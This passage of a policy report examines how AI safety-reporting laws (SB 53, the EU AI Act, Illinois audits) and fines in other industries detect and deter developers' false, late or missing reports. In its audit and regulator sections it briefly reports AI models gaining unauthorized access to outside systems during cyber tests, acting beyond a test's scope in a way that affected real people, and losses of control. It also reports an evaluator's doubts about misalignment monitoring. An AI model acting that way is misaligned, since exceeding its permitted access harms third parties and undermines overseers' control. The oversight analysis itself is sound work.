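SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, gives special protection to a "covered employee", who is responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This employee may report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, not proof, and can make it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The Attorney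 General also runs a hotline.

Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the reporting employee monthly updates, and show the reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused. But *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal think tank LawAI, points out that the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous employee.

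Suppose Tarn fires an engineer three weeks after she tells the Attorney General about the logs. If she sues, she must show that her report probably contributed to the firing. Tarn must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. While the case continues, a judge can order temporary relief, which might include giving her the job back. An appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the judge may make Tarn pay her lawyers' fees.

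Lawyers disagree about what else a whistleblower could recover. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists damages for any harm suffered, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages. SB 53's whistleblower chapter does not provide for damages, but it preserves remedies under other state laws, so a whistleblower could probably seek damages under those laws. The state's own penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI. SB 53's $1 million penalty applies to misreporting and to developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, not to retaliation.

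The first evidence of how often employees use these rights may come in 2027, when the Attorney General must begin publishing anonymized annual reports on covered employees' disclosures.

### The late amendments in California

Legislators narrowed these protections between September 2 and 5, 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Early drafts had protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The newspaper noted that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry and criticized the high threshold for reporting a danger that has not yet caused harm. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk was large enough.

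Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the narrower version. Gandhi argued that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly against companies, and that developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets.

For misreporting, LawAI has a better answer to critics of the narrow definition, which mainly limits who can report a danger that breaks no law. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right. A Tarn salesperson who reasonably believes that the company hid a reportable incident can therefore tell the Attorney General, even if they do not work in safety or expect 50 deaths.

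This doesn't help most contractors, or the staff of outside evaluators, who may see a developer's test results before officials do. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* describes evaluators as the people best placed to oversee models, because they don't share employees' conflicts of interest. SB 53 also doesn't explicitly protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

Employees may also not know whether their company has reported an incident, because the reports are confidential. LawAI thinks this gives companies a reason to tell their staff what they have filed, so that worried employees don't contact the Attorney General unnecessarily. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services is only required to review reports from developers.

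### Whistleblowers in the EU

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, the day the Commission gained its power to fine AI developers. The directive protects current and former employees, contractors and job applicants. It also protects family members, which LawAI considers important in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. A whistleblower may go public if officials fail to act in time or people are in imminent danger. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, before the legal protection began.

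Many of the people who would know about a false report to the AI Office work in the United States. The directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so they would struggle to use it against an American employer. They can still use the anonymous channel, but if their employer identified and fired them, they would have to rely mainly on American law.

### What an auditor would see

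Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028, will check whether a large developer complies with the law's requirements for its frontier AI framework, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). An auditor would compare what the company promised with what it did. If the framework explains how staff identify and respond to critical safety incidents, the auditor has good reason to read the incident records and ask which incidents the company reported.

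An auditor could therefore find an unreported event that the company had written down. If Tarn's engineers opened a ticket about the deleted logs, the auditor could notice that no report followed. The ticket's date would also show when they discovered the problem, so the auditor could tell whether a report was late. But if they repaired the logs without writing anything down, the auditor would probably find nothing. The audit checks compliance, and the auditor doesn't have to search every log for incidents the developer missed.

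Preparing for an outside review can nevertheless expose events that a developer overlooked. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models did), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for the nonprofit evaluator METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

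Anthropic found the fourth incident after an outside request gave it a reason to search its records again. The company had not hidden the incident, so a penalty for concealment would not have revealed it any sooner.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review shows how much an outside evaluator can find, and where it has to trust the developer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would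 detect a higher risk.

Their judgment relied partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have formed too favorable an impression, even if every sentence in it was true.

The reviewers could compare the public report with the internal one, but they worked solely from the internal report, so they could not have found an incident that Anthropic had left out of both. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing.

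Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and argued that evaluators can examine evidence that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish. METR had access to more internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

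According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. That disclosure would help an official decide what to request, but the developer still controls what everyone else can read. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

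A regulator would also struggle to turn doubts like METR's into proof of a false report. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. If Tarn writes that a test found no serious software flaws, an official can check the test results. But experts with full access may honestly disagree with a claim that the overall risk is low, and SB 53 exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

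### Victims, watchdogs and cloud companies

A victim can expose an incident without the developer's help, but may not know whose model caused it. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that after the July attack on Hugging Face, its co-founder Clement Delangue at first assumed a leading AI lab was involved because of the attackers' sophistication. An ordinary company might have blamed human hackers. Anthropic's January incident came to light only when its own staff found the transcripts in August, which suggests the victim either did not notice the intrusion or did not connect it with Claude.

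Journalists and watchdog groups can check whether a developer has published its required documents, and whether those documents agree with each other. The Midas Project found the missing risk tiers in OpenAI's system cards this way. California keeps incident reports and quarterly summaries confidential, so outsiders can't check those unless someone leaks them.

Cloud companies have better evidence of unreported training. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and, at $2 an hour, cost about $140 million. A cloud company would have records of a rental that large. A run at the EU's lower threshold would cost about $14 million, which is easier to overlook among a big customer's bills.

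These records don't show whether a customer used the chips to train one large model, train several small ones, or answer users' questions. The 2024 federal proposal would have required owners of large clusters to report them, but the AI laws now in force don't require cloud companies to send usage records to regulators. Developers that train models in their own data centers leave no such records with another company.

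Even listing the companies that have to report is hard. In January 2026, using public information, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers under SB 53, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer.

### How many officials are checking

At the end of July 2026, the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web. A few weeks later, the office sent information requests to more than 30 companies. That is about one person per company, although some of the requests concerned copyright, and other units may have handled those.

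Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's "resourcing trajectory" did not match its expected work. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain also found the projected staffing and budget inadequate, and recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be more than four times the July number, if both figures cover the same work.

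Before the Commission gained its formal powers, the AI Office and its outside evaluators also had difficulty getting access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. More staff would not have solved that problem. The Commission can now demand access and fine a company that refuses. Government testing can reveal behavior that a developer has not reported. In August the UK's AI Security Institute published an account of an incident in its tests of Mythos 5, in which the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs.

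The states do not appear to have published comparable staffing figures. LawAI says that California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General both need access to specialist expertise, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, has since joined the office. That is a good sign, but one specialist can't check many safety reports in detail.

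SB 53 gives neither agency the power to test models, but the Attorney General can demand records in an investigation. Officials can learn a lot by asking, as shown by OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control, most of which it had not made public.

New York's office has not begun enforcing the RAISE Act, and in August KPMG still described it as an office that the Department of Financial Services would designate. Because the state will charge large developers for the system's running costs, the office should be able to pay for specialists more easily than an agency funded from the general budget. It may still get too few qualified applicants, since developers and evaluators want to hire the same people.

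### Which failures are easiest to find

1. *Late notifications* are the easiest to find because the developer eventually sends the evidence itself. Even if officials must still work out when the developer discovered an incident, they know which incident to ask about.
2. *Missing notifications* are harder to find overall, though this depends heavily on what is missing. Anyone can notice an unpublished framework, and an attack on another company leaves a victim who may complain. Officials will probably hear of an incident that stays inside the developer only from an employee.
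3. *False notifications* are usually the hardest to find, and officials must also show that the statement was wrong, not merely too optimistic. A specific claim about a model's abilities is easier to check, at least for the Commission, which can test the model itself.

An unreported incident with no outside victim can be even harder to find than a false report, because officials have no document to check. Unless an employee speaks up, a developer hiding such an incident is therefore safer filing nothing than filing a false report.

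## Have reporting fines worked in other industries?

For decades, regulators outside AI have fined firms for false, late and missing reports. Their experience suggests that firms report better once they see a regulator enforcing the rules, and that large fines improve reporting much less if they are never imposed. It also suggests that regulators rarely fine large firms enough to hurt them financially.

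Most of this evidence comes from firms that officials caught, so it can't show how many others misreported undetected. There may be few known cases because fines deter nearly all misreporting or because officials miss nearly all of it.

The table covers six large firms. Revenue is for the whole corporate group in the financial year before the penalty.

| Firm | What it failed to report properly | Penalty | Group revenue | Penalty as share of revenue | Penalty as time |
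|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, 2005 | Evidence of a chemical's risks | $10.25 million | $27 billion | 0.04% | 3.3 hours |
| Honda, 2015 | Deaths, injuries and warranty claims | $70 million | $115 billion | 0.06% | 5.3 hours |
| Facebook, 2017 | Its ability to match user accounts | €110 million | €25 billion | 0.44% | 1.6 days |
| General Electric, 2019 | A wind turbine in development | €52 million | €103 billion | 0.05% | 4.4 hours |
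| Sigma-Aldrich (Merck KGaA), 2021 | A research project | €7.5 million | €17.5 billion | 0.04% | 3.8 hours |
| Cruise (General Motors), 2024 | Part of a crash | $2.1 million | $172 billion | 0.001% | 6 minutes |

### Clinical trials: large fines that nobody imposed

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials, which include drug companies, universities and government agencies, to post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov. Results are due one year after the sponsor finishes collecting the main data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor for each day a trial's results are missing. The maximum had reached $14,724 per trial per day by 2025, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. A year of fines at that rate would total $5.4 million, more than five times California's maximum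 for an unreported AI incident.

Missing clinical trial results are unusually easy to count, because sponsors must register a trial long before it has results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (The Lancet, 2020), downloaded the whole registry and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%). Counting late reports, sponsors had reported results for 63.8% of the trials, leaving 1,523 with none.

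DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by then. They found no fines, and no other public enforcement action under the detailed rules that took effect in 2017.

The deadline still had some effect. Submissions rose sharply as it approached, and the median delay was 424 days, only 59 days more than the law allows. Fierce Biotech gives on-time rates of 50% for companies, 34% for other non-government sponsors and 31% for the US government. Sponsors with many registered trials were also far more likely to comply, presumably because they had staff whose job was to file results. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. That would fit companies filing routinely but holding back results they dislike, although the study did not test for motive.

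The fine is also weaker than it looks, because the daily charge begins only if a sponsor has not fixed the problem within 30 days of a formal notice from the FDA. A sponsor can wait for that notice, post the results and owe almost nothing. The FDA also sends a preliminary notice before the formal one, which gives the sponsor another chance. The July 2025 version of SB 53 similarly allowed 30 days to fix the mildest violations, and California's legislators may have been right to drop that provision.

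The FDA's letters themselves seem to get sponsors to report. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, obtained all 58 preliminary notices the FDA sent from 2013 to April 2021. Of these, 57 concerned missing results, and more than 90% of those 57 recipients then reported, typically about three weeks after the letter. The first three sponsors to get a formal notice all reported within a month.

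The evidence on the FDA's letters is encouraging but not conclusive, because the FDA chose whom to write to and nobody compared the recipients with similar sponsors who got no letter. The FDA had also sent few letters, roughly one for every 50 of the almost 3,000 trials that had no reported results at the start of 2021.

FDA (2024) replied to a petition from campaigners who wanted it to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored formal ones. The agency sent 232 preliminary notices between 2013 and April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. A July 2026 copy of FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists eight formal notices and no penalties against the recipients. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the agency wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and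 Addex, in October.

Trial reporting has improved somewhat without a fine. The share of due trials with no results was 36% in September 2019. In 2026 it was 29.6% according to an internal analysis cited in FDA (2026), and 21.5% according to an independent tracker. Some of that improvement comes from older trials having had more time to report late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the average study linked to a new drug approved between 2016 and 2024 took longer than the one year allowed by law to post its results.

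On March 30, 2026 the FDA tried an easier approach and emailed reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. TranspariMED, which campaigns for open trial data, welcomed this in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), because the law is so badly drafted that officials must search each trial's files to determine whether it applies. The group expects the reminders to bring in hundreds of missing results. Christopher Morten, a law professor who helped bring the petition, worried that they would be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the FDA to start imposing fines.

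Both sides could be right about different sponsors. A reminder should be enough for a university that forgot to report, but it gives a company little reason to publish a result that would hurt its share price.

### Chemical risks: an amnesty and a record fine

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act is closer to the AI incident rules, because officials can't know in advance that a report is due. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information suggesting the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The original maximum penalty was $25,000 for each day of violation.

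By 1991 the EPA suspected that companies were holding many unreported studies. In its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program*, it offered to cap total penalties at $1 million for each company that searched its own files and submitted what it found. The company would pay $15,000 for each late study involving effects on people and $6,000 for any other. The EPA also published a guide that year on which results companies had to report.

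A study five years overdue could in theory have cost a company $46 million at the full daily rate, but under the program it cost $6,000. Companies sent in more than 10,000 studies and reports.

The program shows how misleading a record of known violations can be. Companies had kept thousands of reportable studies in their files even though the law had carried a daily penalty for years. Some may have honestly misread a vague reporting duty, and the new guide probably helped them. But the result fits the theory that firms confess to violations when the penalty for doing so is low and predictable.

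A useful side effect of the $1 million limit was that a company had no financial reason to stop searching its files once it had begun. A company reached the limit after 167 ordinary studies and could disclose any others at no extra charge.

The program did not get DuPont to disclose what it knew about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. In 1981 DuPont found PFOA in the blood of a pregnant worker and in her baby. The EPA learned of this only in 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company documents while suing DuPont on behalf of people living near its West Virginia plant.

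The EPA brought two complaints against DuPont in 2004, alleging four violations. The settlement covered these and four more counts based on information the agency obtained later, according to the EPA's page on the case. In December 2005, Granta Nakayama, then the EPA's head of enforcement, asked the agency's appeals board to approve a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million in environmental projects (Nakayama 2005, *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure*). The EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any environmental law (EPA 2005).

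DuPont took in that much in just over three hours. Twenty years of failing to report, at $25,000 a day, would have come to about $180 million for a single count, although the usual five-year time limit on federal penalties would probably have ruled out most of that.

In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 personal injury claims over PFOA, far more than DuPont had paid the EPA. The settlement was compensation for illness, not a penalty for the missing reports. But if the failure to report delayed the lawsuits by two decades, DuPont may well have gained from it even after paying the EPA.

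Collecting reports does not guarantee that anybody reads them. The EPA has since announced that it cleared a backlog of chemical risk notifications.

### Honda and the cap on car-safety fines

Large carmakers must send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a quarterly report listing claims of death and injury, and totals for warranty claims and complaints. Officials use these reports to spot defects early. Between July 2003 and June 2014, Honda left out 1,729 deaths and injuries. It reported 1,114 over the same period, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*, or fewer than two in five of the total.

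In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Honda attributed its omissions to staff who failed to enter the date of a claim in a database, computer code that skipped some incidents, and its own reading of the rule as excluding certain documents from third parties. But Daily Herald's *Honda fined $70 million for not reporting death, injury complaints* reports that Honda admitted it had known about the omissions since 2011 and took three years to act.

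Eight of the unreported cases involved ruptured Takata air bags (Nawaguna, 2015). Faulty Takata air bags later led to the largest car recall in US history.

Honda agreed to pay $70 million, the most NHTSA could get. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Congress had capped the penalty at $35 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA applied the cap twice, once for the unreported deaths and injuries and once for the unreported warranty claims and similar data.

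Because of the cap, most of Honda's omissions added nothing to its fine. The maximum daily penalty was $7,000. If each unreported death or injury counted as a separate violation, Honda would have reached the $35 million cap after three days, and some of the omissions had lasted for years. Honda paid about $20,000 for each death or injury it left out. Ferrari had paid $3.5 million the year before in a case involving three unreported deaths, or more than $1 million for each. NHTSA's cap removed the added penalty for concealing more, whereas the EPA's limit removed it for disclosing more.

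Honda paid its fine in full in January 2015, according to NHTSA. It also had to write new reporting procedures, train its staff every year, file the missing reports, pay for two outside audits and let the public see the audit findings. These conditions probably improved its later reports more than the fine did.

Honda's penalty apparently did not lead Fiat Chrysler to check its own reporting system properly. In July 2015, when the penalty had been national news for half a year, NHTSA staff noticed a discrepancy in Fiat Chrysler's figures. The company then found that it too had been under-reporting deaths and injuries since 2003, and that December it agreed to pay another $70 million. The same month, Congress tripled the cap to $105 million.

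### False answers in EU merger reviews

EU merger control has the closest match to the AI Act's information rules. Companies planning a large merger must describe their business to the European Commission, which can fine them up to 1% of turnover if they intentionally or negligently give incorrect or misleading information. Before 2004 the limit was €50,000 for each infringement, a trivial amount for the firms involved.

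Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014 for about $19 billion. Facebook told the European Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would link its users' phone numbers with Facebook accounts. The Commission concluded that automatic matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. Facebook said the errors were not intentional. It paid €110 million for two infringements. It kept WhatsApp because the Commission had not relied on the false statement alone when it approved the deal.

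General Electric told the European Commission in January 2017 that it was not developing any offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model, but it was offering customers a 12-megawatt one. Somebody outside the company reported this to the Commission within weeks, and General Electric withdrew its notification and filed a corrected one.

When Merck KGaA was buying the laboratory supplier Sigma-Aldrich in 2015, Sigma-Aldrich had to help sell part of its business to Honeywell to get the deal approved. It hid a research project closely linked to that part, according to the Commission to avoid handing the project over.

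Facebook's total fine of 0.44% of turnover was 44% of the 1% ceiling for one infringement. If each of its two infringements had its own ceiling, the fines averaged 22% of the maximum. General Electric's fine was 5% of its ceiling. Sigma-Aldrich's was about 4% of the ceiling based on Merck's turnover, but about 36% of the ceiling based on its own sales in 2014, its last full year as an independent company. It is also uncertain whose turnover counts under the AI Act.

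These percentages give a rough idea of what an AI developer might pay for misleading the Commission. In the earlier example, the invented developer Tarn stood to gain $65 million from a false report, and the EU ceiling was based on a turnover of $20 billion. A fine at Facebook's rate would be $88 million, which would deter Tarn only if it thought its chance of being fined was above 74%. A fine at General Electric's rate would be about $10 million, which could not deter Tarn because it is less than the gain.

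These three cases cannot show whether the higher ceiling has made companies more truthful, because all three companies made their false statements before any company had paid a large fine under the 2004 rules. Facebook was the first to pay one, in May 2017.

The Commission has since punished similar conduct in competition investigations. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million after an employee deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection. In 2025 it fined Eurofield, a French maker of sports surfaces, and its former parent €172,000 for an incomplete answer to an information request. The second fine was small, but it shows that the Commission will penalize companies for omitting information.

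### Cruise's incomplete crash report

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's written report to NHTSA the next day described the collision but left out the dragging. In meetings with officials, Cruise staff played a video of the crash without explaining what it showed, and a bad internet connection sometimes interrupted it. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate.

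Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million: $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report. Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023, so the total equaled about seven hours of its losses that year.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles on October 24, three weeks after the crash, instead of fining the company. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days, its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later, General Motors gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on them.

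The false report was only one cause of Cruise's failure. The department also found that the vehicles were not safe enough for public roads, and General Motors blamed cost and growing competition when it left the business. But Cruise's staff made the damage worse by losing the trust of the officials who decided whether the company could operate.

The threat of suspension also failed as a deterrent. Cruise knew that the department could suspend its permits, but it still withheld information about the dragging. Its staff may have been thinking more about the next day's news coverage than about the regulator.

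### Studies that measure deterrence

Individual cases can't show how many firms a fine deterred. Measuring that requires data on many firms and violations, including which firms paid fines. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their discharges into rivers every month. Over nine years, the mills exceeded their limits for two common pollutants 423 times, and regulators imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

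Shimshack and Ward asked whether mills broke their limits less often in the year after a regulator fined any mill in the same state. They controlled for differences between states and years, for the mills' size and past emissions, and for inspectors' tendency to visit likely offenders. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds. The effect fell to roughly 27% in the second year.

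Nearly all of the reduction came from the example the fine set. The effect shared by every mill in the state was a reduction of about 64%, and the extra effect on the fined mill raised this only to 67%. Managers seem to have seen what happened to their neighbors and concluded that the regulator was serious.

However, formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect on the mills. The FDA's letters may have worked better because posting the results of a finished trial costs little, while keeping a mill within its limits costs money every month. Recipients of the FDA's letters also had reason to think that the agency had singled them out.

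Having a fine mattered more than its size. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by 0.11%, so doubling a fine would cut them by about 7%, if the relationship holds over that range. *Certainty of Punishment* notes that several crime studies found that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity, but that laboratory experiments have found the opposite.

The two-thirds figure calls for some caution, partly because regulators did not choose at random when to impose fines. If they tended to act after a period with unusually many violations, violations might have fallen anyway. The delay of more than five months between a typical violation and its fine makes this less likely. Also, only eight of the 23 regulators imposed any fines.

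Because the mills measured their own pollution, fines might have led them to falsify their reports instead of polluting less. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, which would suggest that they hid violations at other times, and found no significant difference. This is reassuring about paper mills, where false reports could send employees to prison and inspectors visited each mill about once a year. The study excluded fines for reporting errors, so it measures how fines affect pollution but doesn't directly measure how they affect honesty.

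Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to test their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested whether auditors would report more honestly under a different arrangement. For a randomly chosen half of 473 plants, the auditor no longer depended on the plant for work or pay, and other inspectors repeated some of the tests. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

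The experiment reduced false reports without raising any fine, because the auditors had less to gain from misreporting and somebody checked their work. Illinois's AI audits will share only part of this design, because the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and the law does not require a second auditor to repeat the tests.

### What carries over to AI developers

The mill study suggests that one well-publicized fine could improve reporting by several developers. News would travel faster than it did among paper mills, because there are only a few frontier developers and their lawyers follow regulators closely. But the effect probably wouldn't extend to other regulators. Mills learned about the regulator in their own state, and a developer wouldn't learn much about the Commission from a California penalty.

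The effect would probably be strongest for routine documents. A mill gained little enough from one bad month that a $48,000 fine mattered. A developer that delays a launch because of a bad test result could lose a thousand times as much, and a regulator's reputation for imposing small fines would not change its decision. Fiat Chrysler's failure to learn from Honda's penalty also suggests that regulators shouldn't rely on making an example of one company when the fault lies in a reporting system that nobody has checked.

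The FDA has to sort through thousands of trials to find out who owes a report, while an AI regulator would have so few large developers to oversee that it could quickly write to all of them. If the response is similar to the 90% that the FDA's letters received, this should bring in most overdue frameworks and quarterly summaries, provided that officials actually send the letters, but it would not reveal incidents that a developer has decided to hide.

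Having so few cases also makes it harder to learn what works. Shimshack and Ward had almost 33,000 monthly observations. With perhaps a dozen developers and a handful of reportable incidents a year, no study could reliably separate the effect of a fine from the effects of other changes in AI that year.

In most of these industries, regulators could also check something definite, such as whether a mill's discharge exceeded its limit, whether a trial's results were on the website, or whether Honda's report included a particular death claim. AI developers have no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is, so a regulator would find it much harder to show that a report understated the risk.

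The merger cases are more relevant here, because Facebook and General Electric made claims about what their technology could do or what they were building. Each company later contradicted its claim, Facebook by launching a feature and General Electric by offering its turbine to customers. A developer that denied a model could find software flaws would run the same risk of exposure once the public started using the model. A false account of an incident inside the company would be harder to expose, because no later product launch would contradict it.

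Cruise's experience applies least well to frontier developers in the United States. Cruise needed permits to put its cars on California's roads, and the state could withdraw them within weeks without going to court. A frontier developer needs no permit to release a model in any US state. If it left the worst part of an incident out of its report to California, it could keep selling its model while it contested a $1 million penalty in court. The European Commission's power to restrict a model's sale in Europe is closer to the power California had over Cruise.

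## Which other sanctions or changes to the law could deter misreporting?

A developer that lies about safety can already lose far more than $1 million, because older laws protect the investors and government agencies that rely on what it tells them. Those laws work much better against public statements than against confidential reports. Two bills in Congress would allow penalties on AI developers of $1 million or more a day, though neither looks close to passing.

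### False statements to investors

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers misleading statements wherever investors are likely to see them, including a safety report on a company's website. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, has listed its shares. Its transparency report states that its new model can't find serious software flaws, when a test showed that it can. An investor who sues Tarn must prove that:

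- the statement was false or misleading, and important enough to matter to a reasonable investor;
- Tarn knew this or was reckless about it;
- the investor relied on the statement when buying or selling shares, which courts normally presume if the shares trade in a busy market;
- the investor lost money because the truth came out.

The last requirement fits AI badly. News that a model is better at hacking than its developer admitted might raise the share price, leaving investors with no loss to recover. A test result is also less likely to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet than to those in a company that sells only AI.

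When investors do win, they usually win by settlement. The median settlement of a federal securities class action in 2024 was $14 million and the average was about $42 million, according to Cornerstone Research. Alphabet settled for $350 million that year in a case about its social network Google+. Google had discovered in 2018 that a bug in Google+ had exposed users' private data, but did not disclose it. Alphabet then told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed, and investors sued when the press revealed the bug. A payment of that size would deter Tarn from its $65 million lie if Tarn thought its chance of paying was above 19%. The median settlement would not deter Tarn even if it were certain to pay.

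The SEC can also sue, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive $1 million, over statements made after a fatal crash about the safety of the 737 MAX. When sanctions exceed $1 million, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects, which would be at least $20 million on a penalty like Boeing's. SB 53 offers no reward to an employee who exposes a false report.

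The rules are stricter for a company that is about to list its shares, as Anthropic has filed to do. If the registration statement for the sale contains a material falsehood, investors don't have to prove that the company intended it. Directors and the executives who signed the statement are also personally liable, unless they can show that they investigated properly. Unlisted companies such as OpenAI are also subject to Rule 10b-5 when they sell shares, but each investor usually has to prove that they relied on the false statement.

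A false incident report to California would not normally be securities fraud, because the report is confidential and investors can't rely on something they never see. But an honest report could help to prove that a company's public statements were fraudulent. If Tarn reported a loss of control to the state and then told investors that it had never had one, the report would show that Tarn knew its statement was false. A company that has made reassuring public statements therefore has a reason to play down incidents in its confidential reports.

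Silence alone isn't fraud under Rule 10b-5, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie* (2024). It can violate the rule when it makes another statement misleading, for example if a company warns that it "could" lose control of a model when it already has.

### Government customers

The False Claims Act penalizes anyone who knowingly uses a false statement to get money from the federal government, and recklessness counts as knowledge. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower who starts a successful case usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

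In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses while claiming that the systems met security standards. The payment equaled about 20 hours of the company's revenue. The former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million.

The False Claims Act can apply to false statements in a confidential document. Suppose the Pentagon asks for Tarn's latest risk summary before buying $100 million of access to its model, and Tarn provides a false one. If the access was worthless to the Pentagon, Tarn could owe $300 million, three times the Pentagon's loss. The Act would not cover a false summary that Tarn sent only to California, because that would not be a claim for federal money. The falsehood must also have mattered to the decision to pay. Under *Escobar* (2016), if an agency keeps paying after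 it learns the truth, that is strong evidence that the falsehood did not matter.

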